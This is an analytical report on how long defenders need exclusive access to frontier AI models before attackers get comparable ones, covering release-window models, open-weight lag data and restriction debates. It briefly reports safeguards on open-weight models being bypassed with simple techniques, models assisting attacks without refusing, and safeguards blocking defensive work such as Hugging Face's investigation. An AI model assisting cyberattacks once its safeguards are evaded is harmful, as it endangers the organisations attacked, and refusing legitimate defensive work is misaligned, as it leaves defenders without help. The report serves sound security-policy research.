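Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly building exploits for known flaws, rather than to new zero-days. Its analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patched and unpatched software than to search for unknown flaws. Microsoft's October release carried 1,415 security notices, compared with about 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited only one of those flaws by the time Microsoft published them, but they can study the rest to attack systems whose administrators are slow to install the release.

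## How long a head start defenders need

A head start is long enough if defenders have working protection before attackers get a comparable model. Two 2026 papers try to calculate how long a head start defenders need. Commey calculates the chance that defenders finish in time from how fast each side moves. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model the race between attackers and defenders over individual flaws and work out how long an AI company should keep a new model from attackers. Both rely on assumed or estimated inputs, so they are more useful for identifying which delays matter than for choosing a number of days.

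### Two deadlines

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a model that the public does not. Under Commey's condition, the window gives them an exclusive head start only if they deploy their protection before the model is publicly released and before attackers get a substitute, meaning any model good enough for the same task. Attackers might steal the original, buy access through an intermediary, train a copy on its outputs or download a rival's open-weight model.

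The chance of success depends on three numbers:

- m is the rate at which defenders deploy. The average deployment takes 1/m years.
- s is the rate at which attackers get a substitute, which takes them 1/s years on average.
- w is the length of the window in years.

Commey assumes that each side is equally likely to finish on any given day, however long it has already been working. The chance that defenders finish first and within the window is then:

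m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)w))

The fraction is the chance that defenders beat attackers when there is no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average (m = 0.5), attackers take three months (s = 4) and the window lasts a year. The fraction is 0.5 / 4.5, or 0.111, and the bracket is 0.989, so defenders have about an 11% chance of success. A longer window would hardly help. Even if the company never released the model, the chance would still be about 11%, because attackers would usually have a substitute long before the protection was ready.

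Commey's main set of assumptions is more favourable to defenders. Defenders take 4.8 months on average (m = 2.5), and attackers take about a year (s = 0.95). With a six-month window, the fraction is 0.725 and the bracket is 0.822, which gives a chance of about 60%. These rates are illustrative, not estimated from data.

Doubling the window to a year would raise the figure from 60% to 70%. Doubling the speed of deployment instead, and keeping the window at six months, would raise it to 80%. On these assumptions, a company that wants to improve its early-access programme should look at what slows its partners down before it extends the programme.

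The formula describes one typical deployment. It leaves out patches that don't work, leaks from the selected defenders and the large differences between a software company and a hospital.

### When deployment can't happen at once

The formula also allows for defenders finishing on the first day. At m = 2.5, nearly 5% of deployments would be complete within the first week, more than in any later week. Real deployments have steps that take time even when everything goes well, such as testing a patch and waiting for a maintenance window, and the fictional bank needed 68 days.

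Commey considers fixed delays after a public release but not during the window, so the following figures are not his results but an extension of his formula. Suppose no deployment can finish in less than d years. Attackers must still lack a substitute after d years, which has probability e^(−sd), and defenders then have only w − d years left. The new formula therefore replaces w with w − d in the old one and multiplies the result by e^(−sd).

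With a minimum of 0.15 years, or 55 days, the chance that attackers still have no substitute is 0.867. The rest of the formula, with 0.35 years left, gives 0.508. Multiplying the two gives a chance of success of about 44%, down from about 60%.

Much of that fall occurs because the average deployment now takes 6.6 months instead of 4.8. If defenders did the remaining work fast enough to keep the average at 4.8 months, the chance would be 58%. So for a six-month window, the average deployment time matters more than the minimum.

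When defenders have a short head start, the minimum time a defence takes can determine whether they finish before it ends. The original formula gives them a 21% chance of finishing within 0.1 years, about the five weeks that Glasswing's first partners had before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. With a 55-day minimum, the chance is zero. Five weeks can still be useful for protections with a much shorter minimum, such as a firewall filter.

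### A race with more steps for defenders

Landolt and colleagues look at the steps within that deployment time. Their game has three players: an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The company moves first, choosing how many weeks the defender will have the new model before the attacker gets it. Until then, the attacker has to use the previous model.

The defender and the attacker then race over the same flaws. In each one-week round, each can attempt one step on one flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users install the patch gradually over the next nine weeks, and each attack does less damage as more users install it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to write an exploit without having found the flaw.

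Every step except shipping may fail, in which case the player can try again the next week. Nobody has measured the success rates directly, so Landolt and colleagues had a panel of language models estimate them. The panel consisted of GPT-5.1 playing five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. It read benchmark results and the AI companies' own documentation, then estimated the chance that each step succeeds in a given week:

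| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Turn a released patch into an exploit | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 26% chance of success each week takes 1/0.26, or about 3.8 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps gives the expected time for the whole path. With Mythos Preview, an attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks, or about 50 days. A defender with the same model needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks, or about 71 days, including one week to ship the patch. The same method gives these average dates for a single flaw:

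| | Both use Opus 4.6 | Both use Mythos Preview | Only the defender has Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit ready | Day 82 | Day 50 | Day 82 |
| Patch shipped | Day 92 | Day 71 | Day 71 |
| Patch installed everywhere | Day 155 | Day 134 | Day 134 |

When both sides upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the defender ships the patch 21 days sooner, but the attacker has an exploit 32 days sooner. The attacker's lead over the patch grows from 10 days to 22, partly because Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits and partly because a better model doesn't shorten the 63 days of installation.

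As both sides in the full game move from GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender ends up hardly any better off. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place.

If only the defender has the new model, the patch ships about 11 days before the exploit is ready, instead of after it. This head start reduces the damage but does not come close to eliminating it, because most users are still exposed on day 82, when only about one in six has installed the patch. These figures are averages, so in some cases the exploit will still be ready before the patch ships.

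### Where the 168 days come from

The company in the game incurs a penalty for each week it withholds the model. When Landolt and colleagues weighed this penalty against the damage from attacks, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, this window reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27 on the game's scale.

That result is for a game with two flaws. With one flaw, the best window is only 12 weeks. The defender can attempt just one step a week, so a second flaw roughly doubles the work. A large software company can fix many flaws at once, while a volunteer maintainer may be more like the game's defender, with a much longer queue. The right window for a real programme therefore depends heavily on who writes the patches and how many they have to write.

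Landolt and colleagues also tested which success rates most affect the result. Patch testing and patch writing mattered most, both for the success of attacks and for the defender's losses. A company can't do much about an attacker's skill, but it can pay engineers to write and test patches for understaffed projects. The test didn't cover triage, because defenders in the game can start on a patch as soon as they find a flaw. It covered only the skills of AI models, so it doesn't show whether patch testing matters more than installation.

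Several of the inputs are weak:

- **The cost of withholding the model.** Public data don't reveal this cost, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range and chose a value at which the choice of window wasn't trivial. A higher cost gives a shorter window.
- **The time needed to exploit a patch.** The panel's rate implies that an attacker with Mythos Preview takes 24 days on average to turn a released patch into an exploit. PaperCut's attacker needed about four hours, and the game's weekly rounds can't represent anything that fast.
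- **Installation.** The 63 days come from Edgescan's average time to fix a flaw in the software industry. The game treats this average as the date when the last user installs the patch. If users install at a steady rate and the average one takes 63 days, the last one takes about 126.
- **The defender's knowledge.** The defender can see how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. Landolt and colleagues accept that this makes the defender too strong.

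The slow estimate for exploiting patches could also affect the sensitivity result. The attacker's skill at studying patches mattered least in that test, which Landolt and colleagues attribute to the attacker having another route, finding new flaws, that is about as fast. If studying a patch takes hours and finding a new flaw takes weeks, that explanation fails, and how quickly users install patches matters much more. Even in the game, attackers stop exploiting patches once users finish installing them within about 16 days.

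The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 168 days specifically. In the game with one flaw, Landolt and colleagues redrew the success rates 150 times within the panel's range of disagreement. For Mythos Preview, a head start beat both immediate release and permanent secrecy in 95% of the draws, and most of the best head starts were between 9 and 15 weeks. The draws varied only the success rates, so they don't show what would happen if the basic set-up were wrong. Landolt and colleagues don't treat the length of the head start as precise.

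### How far behind open-weight models are

A company can choose when to release its own model, but not when a rival publishes a similar one. A rough guide to when that will happen is how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. In one of these networks, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

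In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and found a lag of six to seven months. Other comparisons give similar results:

| Who compared them | Open-weight model | Similar closed model or lag | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
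| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| US government (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Anthropic, building exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | About 5 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 |

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models for the government. The Anthropic comparison comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In that comparison's exploit test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The last row comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

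Open-weight models are closer to the frontier in general ability than in cyber ability. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their average general lag since January at four months. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. A defender-first window based on the general lag would probably be shorter than the cyber tests justify.

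The 168-day window, about five and a half months, falls inside AISI's range, but the agreement is partly luck because the 168 days depend heavily on an assumed cost. The window also leaves defenders little spare time. In Anthropic's open-source programme, the median flaw across all severities had probably gone more than 164 days without a patch, and defenders would still need time to install one.

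The danger can also grow while the lag stays the same. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At the February rate, a model five months behind can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can, but attackers will have today's best level in another five months. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two months after it announced Mythos Preview, so defenders may still be installing the fixes from one head start when the next begins. The game covers a single release, so it doesn't include this overlap.

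### Why attackers may need more or less time

The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with similar scores. The time until an attacker can use some model to carry out a particular attack can be much shorter.

An attacker with money or government backing may steal a closed model or get access under a false identity. Others may find a way around the safeguards on a public model. Attackers may also not need the best model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) got GLM 5.3 to build Firefox attacks from published fixes, although the model was about half a year behind the best closed models.

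Cost can matter more to an attacker than a few points on a benchmark. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 might prefer about seventy attempts with DeepSeek to one with Claude, if the attack is easy enough for the weaker model to succeed occasionally. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models' performance, so their real lag may be slightly shorter.

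Other differences give defenders more time than the lag suggests. AISI's July tests used networks without active defenders, and the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Real attackers have to find targets, avoid detection and make use of what they steal. A criminal who has downloaded a model may also have to find hardware to run it. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3.

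The choice of test can also change how far behind a model appears. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at developing Chrome exploits, although it beat GLM-5.2. A model four months behind on a mix of short tasks may be much further behind on the one skill an attack requires.

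Experience since the release of GLM-5.3 gives some reason not to assume that a benchmark result marks the start of a wave of attacks. Blanco reported that as of 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had found no serious attack publicly attributed to it. This is weak evidence, because victims rarely know which model an attacker used and may take months to notice a break-in. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reopened the question at the end of October, after the PHP flaws and other critical disclosures.

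Commey's formula also fits open-weight releases poorly, because it assumes that attackers get substitutes at random times, while everyone can download a newly released model on the same day. If such a release is the attackers' only route and comes exactly when a six-month window ends, defenders get the full six months. With the 55-day minimum delay, their chance of finishing in time then rises from 44% to 58%. Defenders who finish late are worse off, however, because every attacker has the model at once.

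### Does withholding delay the wrong people?

The calculations so far cover defenders with early access. Most defenders don't have it, and withholding a model delays them too. Commey argues that restriction delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. A foreign intelligence agency may have several other ways, while a small hospital may have none that its lawyers will accept.

He illustrates this with attackers who get substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders who get them at 0.70. After a year of restriction, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have nothing equivalent, so an immediate release would help a larger share of defenders than of attackers. Withholding the model from an attacker who already has a substitute doesn't reduce that attacker's abilities, but it still deprives defenders of a tool.

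The refusals Hugging Face met while investigating the intrusion it suffered give this argument some support. But the case concerns blocked requests, and the company had a fallback, so the case doesn't show that releasing the restricted models to everyone would have left Hugging Face better off.

GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model that AISI had tested by July, scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. In June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) had warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took this as a sign that nobody could keep the abilities behind such attacks out of the wrong hands any longer, which the GLM-5.2 result suggests was premature for the hardest work. The argument was much stronger for Mythos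 Preview by September, after GLM-5.3, but by then Anthropic had newer models to protect.

The main reply is that most attackers aren't intelligence agencies. Commey separates sophisticated attackers from opportunists, who will misuse a model if it is cheap and easy to get but won't go to much trouble. Restricting access may stop nearly all the opportunists even if it hardly delays the sophisticated attackers. The PaperCut attacks show how much damage one person with an easily available model can do to schools and charities.

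A company also can't recall a released model file once people have copied it, whereas it can withdraw a hosted model or block an abusive customer. The file's safeguards may be weak, and users can remove them. Simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial reason to stress this difference, but AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing.

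Fasano and colleagues defend the limited release of Mythos Preview on the grounds that it gave defenders a temporary advantage. They expected other developers to catch up, and they point to the more than 10,000 flaws that Glasswing partners found first. This is a fair answer to the claim that a temporary restriction is pointless, but it would be stronger if they had said how many of those flaws partners had fixed by the time GLM-5.3 came out.

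Commey's numbers don't settle whether restricting or releasing a model is better for defenders. If attackers get substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, 82% of attackers and 22% of defenders still lack one after a year of restriction, so an immediate release mostly helps attackers. A release can also favour attackers who find substitutes quickly, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

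Commey compared whole policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. An open-weight release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a defender-first window followed by such a release in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and an open-weight release with few safeguards in 7%. He warns against reading these shares as probabilities, because they reflect the ranges he chose. Permanent restriction was best in 8% of cases when he used narrower ranges and in 32% when he used wider ones. Under his main assumptions, a defender-first window came out slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. The best length for the window was 1.72 years, but he doesn't recommend that figure, which was close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

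Companies' own interests can push them towards either mistake. Restricted access protects subscription income even if it gives defenders no useful head start. Open release can attract developers to a company's products while other people bear the cost of misuse. Commey therefore wants companies to tie a defender-first window to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, and to review it when a new foreign model appears or partners fail to deploy what they promised. This would expose a programme that isn't working, but it wouldn't guarantee enough time, because attackers can get a substitute model before defenders achieve any of those results.

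### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that his model needs and that nobody has measured:

1. How long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different kinds of defenders take to get a substitute that they can legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How long defenders take to go from access to tested protection on real systems, including how much this varies.
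4. How many attackers would act only if a public release made it easy, and how much harm they would do.
5. How much extra protection comes from letting more defenders take part, and whether turning a model's abilities into protection costs more than turning them into attacks.
6. How often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

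The benchmark lag only partly substitutes for the first item, because it covers one route and doesn't measure how attackers put the model to use. Better data will be hard to get, because attackers don't report when they acquired a model. Investigators can sometimes work it out after an attack, as GreyNoise did for PaperCut, but only for attackers who get caught.

The third item is the deployment lag. Model companies know when they approved each partner, and partners know when they installed each fix, so together they could calculate the lag without publishing details of any flaw. Commey wants them to record these dates while a programme is running because otherwise, he writes, nobody can tell a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection".
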